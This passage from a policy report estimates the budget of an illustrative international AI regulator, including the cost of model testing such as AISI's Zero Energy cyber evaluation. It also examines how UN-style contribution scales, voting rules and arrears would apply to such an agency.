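The UN's standard costs provide a check on the $250,000. *Budget and financing of the Advisory Centre*, from the UN's trade-law body (UNCITRAL), is a sample budget for a 21-person legal centre. It uses 2023 figures based mainly on Vienna. A director (grade D2) costs $238,700 a year. Professional staff cost $201,900 (P5, the most senior), $178,700 (P4), $152,900 (P3) and $126,400 (P2), and an assistant (G5) costs $74,814.

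If the illustrative agency employed 10 directors, 50 people at P5, 120 at P4, 110 at P3, 40 at P2 and 70 assistants, its 400 staff would cost $61 million at UN rates, an average of about $152,600 each. Even if all 400 were directors, they would cost $95.5 million, so the assumed $100 million is high.

Inflation and technology costs account for some of the gap. If costs rose by 3.8 percent a year, the rate used in the IAEA's budget plan, the $61 million would have become about $68 million by 2026. Computers, software and communications would add $4 million at UNCITRAL's rates. That leaves about $28 million for recruitment, relocation, training and, above all, competing with AI companies' salaries. If the agency spent all of it on 150 technical specialists, each could cost about $184,000 more than an ordinary UN employee of the same grade. The $250,000 is therefore plausible if the agency is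 allowed to pay some people well above the UN scale, but too high otherwise.

The smaller budget items are easier to justify. UNCITRAL allows $5,000 per trip for members' representatives, so sending nine inspectors would cost about $45,000. That leaves $105,000 of each visit's budget for equipment, shipping and interpreters. At UNCITRAL's rate, which excludes rent, maintaining offices for 400 people would cost about $4.6 million. The remaining $7.4 million of the premises budget would have to cover rent and the secure rooms.

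The cost of security is harder to estimate because a serious failure can do so much damage. The OPCW set aside almost €1.8 million for 2026 in a special fund for cybersecurity, business continuity and physical security, partly to finish improvements it began planning after demonstrators broke into its headquarters in 2021. The illustrative agency would need to spend much more because it would hold the files of models worth billions of dollars.

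The budget also leaves out some costs. UNCITRAL adds a 5 percent reserve for unforeseen costs, which here would be another $10 million. It estimates about $405,000 for a one-week annual meeting with documents and interpretation in the six UN languages, and $230 per 330-word page for translation. Those sums are small for a $200 million agency, but translation could become expensive if the regulator has to translate technical evidence for every disputed inspection.

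### Which assumption moves the total most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the rest of the illustrative budget alone.

| Change | New total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost the UN average of $152,600 each | $161 million | −$39 million |
| Staff cost $350,000 each | $240 million | +$40 million |
| 600 staff instead of 400 | $250 million | +$50 million |
| Computing and model access double | $260 million | +$60 million |
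| Inspections double to 200 | $215 million | +$15 million |
| Security costs double | $213 million | +$13 million |
| The host state provides premises free | $188 million | −$12 million |

Staff is the agency's largest cost, but a fairly predictable one, because the agency decides how many people to hire and at what grades. It has much less control over computing costs, which depend on how many models developers release, how long each test runs and what chips cost. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100 chips would cost more than $31 million, most of a year's computing budget.

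Research would change the total far more than any row in the table. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI produces cutting-edge research with $30 million of computing a year, according to Curl, so the illustrative agency could pay for a modest research programme with whatever it didn't spend on testing from its $60 million for computing and model access. Curl also cites an estimate of $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme to give researchers computing power. A programme of that size would raise the agency's computing costs to about $433 million a year and its whole budget to $593 million. A research laboratory could therefore cost more than the regulatory work, so states should be careful about adding one to the regulator's mandate.

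Another 100 inspection visits would cost $15 million if the number of staff stayed the same, as the table assumes, but $27.5 million if they required 50 more inspectors. Even the higher figure is less than the cost of doubling computing and model access, which suggests that an agency short of money should protect its inspections and look for savings in how it runs its tests.

Inflation also reduces what the budget can buy, though less visibly. The IAEA's secretariat asked for a 2026–2027 budget that would keep pace with prices, but members froze it at the 2025 level, which cut €51 million from the two-year plan. The OPCW's budget has fallen even in cash terms, from €85.1 million in 2024 (OPCW 2024) to €82.9 million in 2026. If members froze the illustrative agency's $200 million budget for five years while prices rose by 3.8 percent a year, it would buy what $166 million buys today, a loss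 of $34 million, which is more than the combined cost of inspections and security.

### What it costs to test a model

A single run of AISI's hardest cyber test can cost little. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards.

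The $168 covers the model's computing during one attempt, but not the work of building the network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A configuration error still gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. People have to find such errors, decide whether they invalidate the result, and read the records of each run to see how the model got in.

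If ten of the illustrative agency's staff worked on a similar test for five months, at $250,000 a year each, their time would cost a little over $1 million, as much as 6,200 runs at the median price. If the agency had to replace 20 tests of this difficulty every year, building them would occupy about 83 people, a fifth of its staff. Most of the cost of evaluation would then be staff costs, which the price of a run does not include.

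The faster models improve, the more often the agency must replace its tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed AISI's earlier simulated network, The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI then built harder networks, and by December two models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy, which AISI's chief executive had expected to remain unsolved for much longer. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders, which are people or software that respond to the attack. Such tests would be more realistic but more expensive to build and run.

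The price of a run can rise or fall. A newer model may finish the same test for less. Solving Zero Energy cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra, about two and a half times as much as with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Prices also vary between developers. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

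Hard tests push costs back up. In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, adding 20 points takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens. A run that cost $10, about the average in those tests, would cost $160. An agency that stopped at $10 might conclude that a model was harmless when an attacker with more money could get much better results from it.

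Confidence in a negative result is even more expensive. If a model fails a test 12 times out of 12, its true chance of success on each attempt could be as high as 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. To bring that below 1 percent, the agency would need about 300 failures in a row, assuming the runs are independent. At $168 a run, this would cost an affordable $50,000 or so for a single test. But if the illustrative agency applied 20 tests to 60 models a year, 300 runs per test would cost $60.5 million, compared with about $2.4 million for 12 runs per test. The larger sum exceeds the agency's whole budget for computing and model access, which must also cover repeating declared training runs.

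The agency could save money by using 300 runs only for the most dangerous capabilities, or by stopping as soon as a model succeeds. It could also accept free access from developers. According to HM Treasury, the British government expects OpenAI and Anthropic to support its new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits. That is about $268 million, more than the illustrative agency's yearly budget. Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, so they could easily make such an offer. A regulator would find it hard to refuse, even though it would come from the companies whose models it tests.

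## How mandatory contributions are divided among members

Many organisations avoid most of the argument over how much each member pays by copying the UN's scale of assessments, the table that fixes each member's percentage of the budget. For example, FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) lists the rates at the UN's food and agriculture agency as 22.000 percent for the United States, 20.006 percent for China and 6.931 percent for Japan, all within 0.002 percentage points of the UN's own rates. An AI regulator would probably copy the scale too, as the ISIA draft proposes, and would then adopt the UN's compromises over which states count as poor and how much a single state should pay.

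### How the UN calculates its scale

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets every member's rate for 2025 to 2027, on the principle that states should contribute broadly according to their capacity to pay. The UN Committee on Contributions, an 18-member technical body, prepares the scale, and its *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) shows each step of the calculation for each country.

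The calculation starts with gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents, converted into dollars. UN statisticians average it over three years (2020–2022) and over six (2017–2022). They carry out every later step once for each period, then average the two results. A short period reflects what a country can afford now, while a long one smooths out booms and crises. The statisticians told the committee that the choice of period affects the result more than any other element, and that no period is technically better than another.

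For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, the statisticians next subtract 12.5 percent of external debt from each year's income, assuming that countries repay their debts in eight years. The deduction helps 121 countries but shifts only 0.766 percentage points of the scale. Repayment has recently taken about 9.5 years, so the deduction is somewhat generous. Some committee members also complain that most of the relief goes to upper-middle-income countries, including some that make large foreign loans themselves.

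The third step matters much more. A country gets a discount if its income per person is below the world average. Let s be its share of world income after the debt adjustment, y its debt-adjusted income per person, and T the world average income per person. If y is less than T, the country's new share s′ is:

s′ = s × [1 − 0.8 × (1 − y/T)]

In the committee's example, the average income per person is $5,000 and one country's is $1,000. That country is 80 percent below the average, so its share falls by 0.8 × 80 = 64 percent. Countries above the average make up the difference in proportion to their shares, except for the country at the ceiling. For the current scale, the average was $11,897 over three years and $11,473 over six.

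The last step in the calculation is to apply three limits. Every member pays at least 0.001 percent of the total (the floor), each of the least developed countries pays at most 0.01 percent, and no member pays more than 22 percent (the ceiling). Other members pay the amounts that the two upper limits cut.

| Percentage after each step | Income | Debt | Low income | Floor and least-developed cap | Ceiling (final rate) |
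|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 19.374 | 20.004 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 5.568 | 6.595 | 6.614 | 6.930 |
| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.055 | 1.106 |
| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.169 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

India's share of contributions is about a third of its share of world income, and Bangladesh's is about one forty-sixth. Japan's share of contributions is 26 percent higher than its share of world income. The United States is the only country that gains from the ceiling on contributions, which has fallen from 39.89 percent in 1946.

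The low-income step raised Japan's share by 18 percent but China's by only 5 percent. This implies that China's income per person was above the world average in one of the two calculations, presumably the three-year one, and below it in the other. If it is above the average in both next time, China will lose its remaining discount. China's final rate had already risen from 15.254 percent in the previous scale. For an agency with a $200 million budget, that increase would have raised China's contribution from $30.5 million to $40 million.

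The low-income discount is also the most disputed part of the method. On the six-year figures, 106 of the 133 countries that receive it are middle-income. Some committee members want to limit it to poorer countries, while others want to keep the world average as the threshold because they think it reflects economic reality. With the current threshold, the discount shifts 8.537 percentage points of the scale. With the World Bank's line for low-income countries, $1,053, it would shift only 0.131. According to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*, the committee put off the question again in June 2025. The General Assembly wants recommendations by late 2027. A regulator that tied its dues to the UN scale would have to accept the outcome, although its own members might have voted differently.

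### Dividing the $200 million

The third column shows what members would owe the illustrative agency at UN rates if all 193 UN members took part. The last column shows what the remaining members would owe if the United States left or never joined and they still raised $200 million.

| Member | UN rate | Yearly contribution | Without the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $44.0 million | none |
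| China | 20.004% | $40.0 million | $44.0 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | $13.9 million | $18.6 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $11.4 million | $15.3 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $8.0 million | $10.7 million |
| India | 1.106% | $2.2 million | $3.0 million |
| A member at the floor | 0.001% | $2,000 | $2,690 |

The 28 members paying the minimum would contribute $56,000 in total, less than a quarter of the cost of one employee. The United States would pay far more, but the agency would add only about 6 percent to what it owes toward the UN's regular budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* puts that budget at $3.45 billion for 2026, and the American share of 22 percent is $759 million.

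The last column leaves out the United States, so the other members' rates add up to 78 percent. China's share of that is 20.004 ÷ 78, or 25.6 percent, which the ceiling reduces to 22 percent. The other members must cover the remaining 78 percent of the budget, but their old rates add up to only 78 − 20.004 = 57.996 percent. Each of them therefore pays 78 ÷ 57.996, or about 1.345, times its old rate, an increase of about 34.5 percent. If the cap for the least developed countries stayed in place, the eight countries at the cap would still owe $20,000 each and the others' increase would hardly change.

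The ceiling therefore lowers China's contribution at the expense of countries like Japan and India. Without it, China would owe $51.3 million, and the other members' contributions would rise by 28 percent instead of 34.5 percent. The regulator could easily end up with such a ceiling, since organisations tend to keep it whoever their members are. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, has applied a 22 percent ceiling since 2002, even though the United States had left several years earlier.

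If China stayed out as well, the others would pay 72 percent more than the UN rates, and Japan's bill would reach $23.9 million. A coalition of willing states without either AI superpower, as Chesterman and Hall propose, would be even smaller, so it would need a cheaper agency or much higher contributions. The members could instead let the budget shrink. The lost American contribution of $44 million would be slightly more than the illustrative agency spends on inspections, security and premises together.

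### Shipping, trade and self-chosen shares

National income is a weak indicator of how involved a state is in AI. Curl recommends basing the contribution scale on the organisation's purpose, so that members who benefit more pay more, and cites the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) as examples.

The IMO charges mainly by the size of each member's merchant fleet. IMCO, as the organisation was then called, set out an earlier formula in *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1965). Each member paid a basic sum of $2,000, $4,000 or $10,000, depending on its UN rate, plus a charge for the tonnage on its register. Members revised the formula in 1991, and IMO's *Results-Based Budget for the 2024-2025 Biennium* (2024) still refers to that revision.

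Tonnage favours countries whose shipowners register their vessels abroad. Liberia has 18.1 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, so it would owe 18.1 percent of a budget divided by tonnage alone, compared with 0.001 percent of the UN's. Liberia can recover the money through registration fees, which makes this less unfair than it looks. But owners choose their flag, and a country can reduce its contribution by letting its fleet sail under another country's. Some ships are not counted at all. Lloyd's List describes a growing "shadow fleet" that draws vessels into small and often fake registries.

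The WTO charges members by their share of international trade, which favours large economies that trade relatively little and costs small, open ones more. In 2023 Japan paid 3.791 percent, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), less than half its UN rate of 8.033 percent at the time. India paid 2.341 percent, more than twice its UN rate, and Ireland paid 1.877 percent, more than four times its UN rate. The United States seems to gain as well. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters in 2026, says it owes the WTO about 23 million Swiss francs. If that is one year's contribution, it is about 11 percent of the WTO's budget, or half the American rate at the UN. Trade is hard to hide because the other country records it too, but companies can change where they book it, particularly when they sell services or license patents to their own subsidiaries.

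At the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, each state chooses how many units it will pay. The Permanent Court of Arbitration has a similar system, which UNCITRAL's *Financing of the Advisory Centre and the entry into force* explains. The court's members pick one of the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, from which WAICO's scale also starts, and the court's budget sets the price of a unit each year. States find this easy to accept because nobody imposes a figure on them, but it also rewards those that choose a low one. Since 2022 the court has encouraged its members to match or exceed their UN rates, which suggests that some were paying too little.

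Suppose the illustrative agency's members had chosen 200 units in total, at $1 million each, and the largest member cut its share from 44 units to 24. If the budget stayed the same, each unit would cost $1.11 million. The largest member would save over $17 million, and every other member would pay 11 percent more for the same number of units.

### Discounts and contribution classes

The IAEA kept a scale close to the UN's but for decades charged poorer members less than their normal share of the cost of safeguards, leaving richer members to pay the difference. Many of the poorer members had little nuclear material to inspect and cared more about the agency's work in medicine and farming. The same argument for a discount would appeal to countries without large data centres. If verification took up half of the illustrative agency's budget and India paid half its normal rate for it, India's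 bill would fall from $2.2 million to $1.7 million.

Such a discount invites disputes about what counts as verification. For example, the regulator's computers would serve both the inspectors who rerun training jobs and the staff who test models, so members with a discount would want to count them as verification. The IAEA also splits each member's bill between euros and dollars, which reduces its exposure to exchange rates. This practice is less contentious and worth copying. For 2026, Afghanistan owes the IAEA €18,020 plus $2,894.

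The newest design comes from negotiations on an advisory centre to help states, especially poorer ones, with investment disputes. UNCITRAL's *Summary of the third meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026) describes three models for dividing the centre's $4.5 million budget. Models A and B would put countries in three or five groups and charge each country in a group the same number of units. Supporters liked that a government would know its bill before joining. Critics said fixed units would burden developing countries more heavily.

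The meeting recommended Model C, which divides each member's UN rate by the sum of all members' rates and then caps the resulting share. Each of the least developed countries pays at most 1 percent of the budget. For other members, the cap is 2.5 percent for UN rates up to 0.02 percent, 5 percent for rates up to 0.2 percent, 7.5 percent for rates up to 1 percent, and 10 percent for higher rates.

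Caps as low as these work badly when few states have joined. UNCITRAL's secretariat tested a simple 10 percent cap on a hypothetical group of 20 founding members that included France and Thailand. Without a cap, four rich members would have paid 83 percent of the budget. The cap shifted much of that cost to the next-largest contributors, and Thailand's share rose from about 2 percent to 10 percent. Thailand's cap would be slightly lower under Model C, at 7.5 percent. But the Model C caps for those 20 members add up to only 106 percent of the budget, so nearly all of them would have to pay their maximum.

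With 193 members, only the United States and China would reach their caps. Each would owe the illustrative agency $20 million, and everyone else would pay 38 percent more than at UN rates, but the agency would depend less on either country. If the United States left, Japan would reach its cap and most other members' bills would rise by about 14 percent, compared with 34.5 percent under the 22 percent ceiling. Germany, for example, would pay $15.7 million with the United States inside and $17.8 million after it left, compared with $11.4 million and $15.3 million under the 22 percent ceiling. Because Germany would pay less under the 22 percent ceiling in both cases, the lower ceiling makes sense only for members that care more about keeping their bills steady than keeping them low.

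Model C also has a loophole that matters more for AI than for investment disputes. It charges a regional organisation, such as the European Union, the average of its member states' UN rates. The 27 EU states have a combined rate of 22.2 percent but an average of 0.82 percent. If the EU joined the illustrative agency in place of its members, it would owe about $1.6 million instead of the $44 million they would owe separately. The rule is harmless as long as the states join too, but when they don't, an AI regulator should charge the bloc the sum of their rates.

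### A scale based on AI chips

The equivalent of tonnage for an AI regulator would be computing capacity. A state whose companies run most of the world's AI chips creates most of the inspectors' work, so there is a good case for sending it most of the bill. (One could answer that the whole world benefits when nobody trains a dangerous model, and that the whole world should therefore pay.)

As an invented example, suppose the members together declare 20 million chips of equal power. If the agency divides its $200 million budget in proportion to the chips each member declares, each member pays $10 per chip.

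| Member | Chips | No ceiling | 22 percent ceiling | Per chip with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 12 million | $120 million | $44 million | $3.67 |
| State B | 3 million | $30 million | $44 million | $14.67 |
| State C | 2 million | $20 million | $44 million | $22.00 |
| All others | 3 million | $30 million | $68 million | $22.67 |

Without a ceiling on contributions, State A pays 60 percent of the budget, and the agency could hardly survive if State A left. Applying the UN's ceiling makes the members with the fewest chips pay six times as much per chip as State A, which defeats the purpose of the scale.

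Without a ceiling, State A would save $4.2 million a year by hiding a million chips, and the others would pay 5 percent more. A million H100s cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices, so no government would take that risk just to reduce its dues. But if a state had other reasons to hide chips, such as a treaty limit on training, its finance ministry would also have a reason to favor undercounting. The ceiling removes this incentive for State A, which would pay $44 million whether it declared 12 million chips or 11 million, but State C could save $6.7 million by hiding 500,000.

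States are likely to reduce their contributions by legal means more often than by hiding chips in warehouses. A state could write off old chips early, or split clusters to stay below the size at which they count. Companies could build data centres in countries that pay little. Counting chips by the owner's nationality would prevent this but encourage companies to set up foreign subsidiaries. The figures would also need updating every year because capacity grows so quickly. Many members of the UN committee oppose annual updates even for national income, because they make contributions less predictable and national budgets harder to plan.

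The agency could reduce these problems by counting chips from manufacturers' sales records instead of states' declarations, and by using the count to divide only part of the bill, as the IMO has done with tonnage. If members split $150 million according to the UN scale and $50 million according to chip counts, hiding a million chips would save State A only about $1 million, and the agency could still cap any member's share of the $150 million.

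### Whether paying more should bring more votes

UN members that contribute more do not get more votes on the budget. According to Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, the General Assembly decides on the budget by a two-thirds majority with one vote per country, although it usually reaches consensus without voting. The Assembly adopted the current scale of contributions by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

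In the illustrative agency, that rule would let the 129 members who pay least, two-thirds of the membership, pass a budget over everyone else's objections. Together they would contribute 1.7 percent of it, or about $3.5 million. The United States and China would together contribute $84 million and have two votes. A large payer in that position can reasonably ask why it should join, and if it does join, its strongest means of influence is to pay late or not at all. The UN's habit of deciding by consensus reduces the problem by giving large payers an informal veto, but no treaty can guarantee that the agency's members would follow the same habit.

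Votes in proportion to payment would be worse for a regulator. The United States and China would together have 42 percent of the votes, enough to block anything that needed two-thirds, and limiting inspections is one of the few things they might agree on. If dues were based on chips, State A would have an outright majority, so the state with the most to inspect would control the inspectorate. A state could also gain votes by declaring more chips than it had, which would reverse the incentive to hide them. Curl suggests separating dues from votes to give developing countries a greater role, and cites the physics laboratory CERN, where each member has one vote whatever it contributes.

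Contributions can also give members influence less directly. In the talks on the advisory centre, some participants preferred Model A partly because the composition of the executive committee might depend on contributions, and they did not want paying members to lose their say in who sits on it. Members can also press for staff posts in return for their dues.

A reasonable compromise would be to require a double majority for the budget, with support from two-thirds of the members and from members who together pay more than half the contributions. The United States and China could not block a budget without allies who paid another 8 percent of contributions, and the 129 smallest payers could not pass one by themselves. Decisions on rules and inspections could stay at one vote per member, so that no state could pay for lenient treatment.

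The ISIA draft on If Anyone Builds It has no such safeguard for its conference, where each member has one vote. It lets the Executive Council set a floor and a ceiling for the scale. The council's five permanent members would pay 52 percent of the dues at UN rates but hold only 5 of its 15 seats. Japan and Germany would pay another 12.6 percent without a guaranteed seat. Eight votes are enough to change the ceiling, so the ten elected members could raise it even if all five permanent members objected.

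In practice that power is limited. The UN's method would currently assign the United States 25.3 percent without a ceiling, so abolishing the ceiling would add at most $6.6 million a year to the American share of a $200 million budget. Lowering the ceiling could move far more money, as the 10 percent cap shows, and the draft sets no minimum on how low the council may go. The draft also doesn't say how the scale should change if a large state stays out. Negotiators could settle both points by writing the ceiling and a rule for recalculating the scale into the treaty, so that a finance ministry could work out its largest possible share before its government signed.

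## Getting members to pay in full and on time

A treaty can oblige each member to pay its share, but it cannot guarantee payment. No court can seize the money from a finance ministry, and an organisation cannot sue a member for its dues at the International Court of Justice, which hears contested cases only between states. The organisation can send reminders, negotiate and take away privileges. On 30 April 2026, members owed the UN $2.8 billion for its regular budget alone, and the UN expected its cash to run out in mid-August.

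### How a budget becomes a cash shortage

The General Assembly usually approves the UN's regular budget in December. The secretariat then works out each member's bill, and members have 30 days to pay. According to *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis*, an analysis by the human rights organisation ISHR, only about 21 percent of members pay within the 30 days, another 23 percent by the end of June and 22 percent by the end of September. Salaries are due every month, so the UN fills the gap from its reserves.

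By the end of September 2025 those reserves were nearly gone. The UN had borrowed everything in its Working Capital Fund, which exists to cover late payments, and expected to start on a second reserve in October. Catherine Pollard, the UN's management chief, told the Assembly's budget committee that after that it would have only the surplus cash of closed war crimes tribunals (United Nations, 2025). Only 151 of the 193 members paid in full that year, ISHR reports, and the UN ended it with a record $1.57 billion in arrears on the regular budget.

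Guterres had proposed cutting the 2026 budget by $577 million, or 15 percent, and removing 2,681 posts, according to the United Nations. The Assembly settled on a budget of $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, as IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports. About 2,900 posts were cut on 1 January. By October the secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, and Guterres was proposing a further cut of $40.8 million for 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

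Those cuts helped the UN's cash position less than one might expect, because a smaller budget also meant smaller bills for members. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that a smaller budget cannot fix a payment problem, and the following months support that view. By the end of April 2026 the UN had collected 51.4 percent of the year's dues, slightly more than at the same point in 2025, according to the UN's *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). More members had paid in full than at that time of year in any of the previous 20 years. The UN was still short of cash, because the United States owed $2.04 billion of the $2.8 billion outstanding and China owed another $429 million.

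The UN therefore spent less than members had approved, which affected hiring, peacekeeping and aid. In early July its controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the UN had no cash beyond August. He promised to save September's meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", as The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) reports. A large American payment in September eased the crisis. In October India's delegate said unpaid regular-budget dues were $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and one member owed over 90 percent of the arrears, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

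Countries that pay on time can end up lending money to those that don't. When the UN's separate peacekeeping budget runs short, the UN delays repaying governments for the equipment they supply to its missions. It owed these governments, many of them from developing countries, about $483 million in May 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026). An AI regulator could similarly be late in paying the companies that rent it computers and the governments that lend it staff.

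### Returning money that never arrived

One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money against its members' future bills, even when it had underspent because members hadn't paid. It was then giving them credit for money it had never received, which reduced the next year's income and caused more underspending. The rule is sensible when a project costs less than planned, since it stops a secretariat from padding its budget and keeping the difference.

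Suppose the illustrative agency follows this rule, keeps its budget at $200 million, and has one member with a 22 percent share that never pays. In the first year it receives and spends $156 million, so $44 million of the budget is unspent. The paying members get 78 percent of that, or $34.3 million, as credits. (The debtor gets the other $9.7 million taken off its debt.) In the second year the paying members therefore send only $121.7 million. If *c* is one year's income in millions of dollars, the next year's income is

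156 − 0.78 × (200 − *c*) = 0.78*c*

so the agency loses 22 percent of its income every year, not just once. By the fifth year it would have $57.7 million. The UN declined more slowly because its debtors usually paid something, but its controller calculated that it would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about 13 percent of the 2026 regular budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

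On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so the UN now returns unspent funds only when it has the cash to back them (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). Under the new rule, the illustrative agency's income would stay at $156 million instead of shrinking each year. Britain supported reconsidering the old rule but warned that a careless change could affect timely payment. That worry is reasonable, because the paying members lose a discount while the debtor still owes the same amount. A new regulator should adopt the cash-backed version in its first financial regulations, before any member relies on the credits.

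### Losing the vote

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed the contributions it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can still let the member vote if it failed to pay for reasons beyond the member's control. The IAEA's statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governs the OPCW, contain almost the same rule.

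Suspending a state's vote works quickly when the state owes little. In 2021 Libya, Niger and Zimbabwe regained their votes about a week after losing them, by paying $705,391, $6,733 and $81,770 respectively, according to The New Arab's *Libya, Niger and Zimbabwe pay up to recover UN voting rights*. In February 2025 a letter from the United Nations listed nine states over the limit for unpaid contributions. Five soon left the list, including Congo, which needed to pay $11,454, Grenada, which needed to pay $16,001, and Ecuador, the largest debtor of the five, which needed to pay $3.3 million. Afghanistan, Bolivia, Venezuela, and São Tomé and Príncipe remained on the list, though São Tomé and Príncipe had permission to vote.

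Venezuela owes nearly 16 years of dues and would have had to pay $115.7 million to get below the limit in 2025. A Russian deputy foreign minister told *Izvestia* that American sanctions had made payment technically impossible, according to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet. Russia has an interest in blaming Washington, and a 16-year debt must have begun well before Venezuela lost its vote in 2020. But if sanctions block the payments, taking away Venezuela's vote cannot make it pay.

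The best test of the rule on a large debtor came in 2026. The United States owed about $3.88 billion on 30 September 2025, just under the amount that would have lost it its vote in 2026, according to casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*. A year later, a week before the leaders' meeting, it paid $725 million towards the regular budget, days after paying $102 million for peacekeeping, according to Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that a UN spokesman said this removed the risk of losing the vote in 2027. Unlike Libya, Niger and Zimbabwe, which had to win back their votes, the United States paid before losing its own.

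So the rule probably does affect large debtors, but mostly by leading them to keep their debts just under the limit. On 30 September 2026 the United States owed $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). In the illustrative agency, a member with dues of $44 million a year could pay almost nothing for two years and keep its vote. After that it would have to pay about $44 million a year to keep its debt below $88 million, but it would never have to repay that debt, so the rule would in effect give it a permanent, interest-free loan. Charging interest at 6 percent would add $5.3 million a year to the debt, though a government that refuses to pay its dues may refuse to pay the interest too.

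A large state also has less to lose if Article 19 suspends its vote in the General Assembly. A permanent member keeps its veto in the Security Council, and a country with many allies and a large aid budget has other ways to influence the Assembly. Other members may be afraid to enforce the rule against a state they need.

The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN peacekeeping operations that they considered unlawful. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), its best-known ruling on dues, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to five that the costs of the UN forces in the Congo and the Middle East were expenses of the organisation, which members must pay in the shares set by the General Assembly. The ruling was an advisory opinion. By 1964 the Soviet Union's arrears had passed the two-year limit for keeping its vote in the Assembly. The Assembly avoided almost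 all formal votes for a whole session so that it would not have to decide whether the Soviet Union could vote. In August 1965 the United States stopped insisting that the Soviet Union lose its vote, and reserved the right to withhold payments itself.

For an AI regulator, the opinion supports charging a state for inspections that it opposed. The treaty should state this rule explicitly, because states are likely to dispute the legality of inspections. It should also apply the voting penalty to the Executive Council, which approves challenge inspections in the ISIA draft. If a large debtor lost its vote only in the conference, it could still vote on these inspections, which it would care about most.

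### Withholding and withdrawal

Some causes of American arrears to the UN have little to do with the government of the day. Since the 1980s the United States has usually paid late in the calendar year because its financial year starts in October. A 1994 US law also caps the country's share of peacekeeping costs at 25 percent, while the UN charges it 26.15 percent. On the $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget for 2026–2027, that gap would add about $59 million to the debt in one year, even if the administration paid everything the law allowed. Before ratifying, each member of an AI regulator should check that its own laws let it pay the highest share the treaty could impose.

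Other withholding is deliberate, and it has brought results. In 1999 Congress offered $926 million towards American arrears if the UN met conditions that included a lower ceiling on contributions. The Assembly reduced the ceiling from 25 to 22 percent the next year. In August 2026 an American official again made payment depend on continued UN reforms. The following month a State Department spokesman described a drive to cut more than $1 billion from the UN's budget and said 4,000 posts had been identified that could go, according to Prokerala's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026). China's delegate had objected in May to payments with "strings attached", but China itself owed money at the time, including $870 million for peacekeeping.

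A member that dislikes the penalties can also leave. The Trump administration is withdrawing the United States from more than 30 UN bodies. It gave notice to the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025, and the departure took effect on 22 January 2026 with about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress made paying the current year's dues a condition of leaving, but the WHO had no way to enforce this. In May 2025 the WHO's other members approved a 2026–2027 budget 21 percent below the original plan and raised their own assessed contributions by 20 percent.

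Losing a member would hurt an AI regulator more than losing that member's dues. If the United States left the illustrative agency, the other members could replace its $44 million but not the agency's right to enter American data centres. A penalty harsh enough to make a large member leave would therefore be a mistake, and the large members would know this.

### Cutting money before it is due

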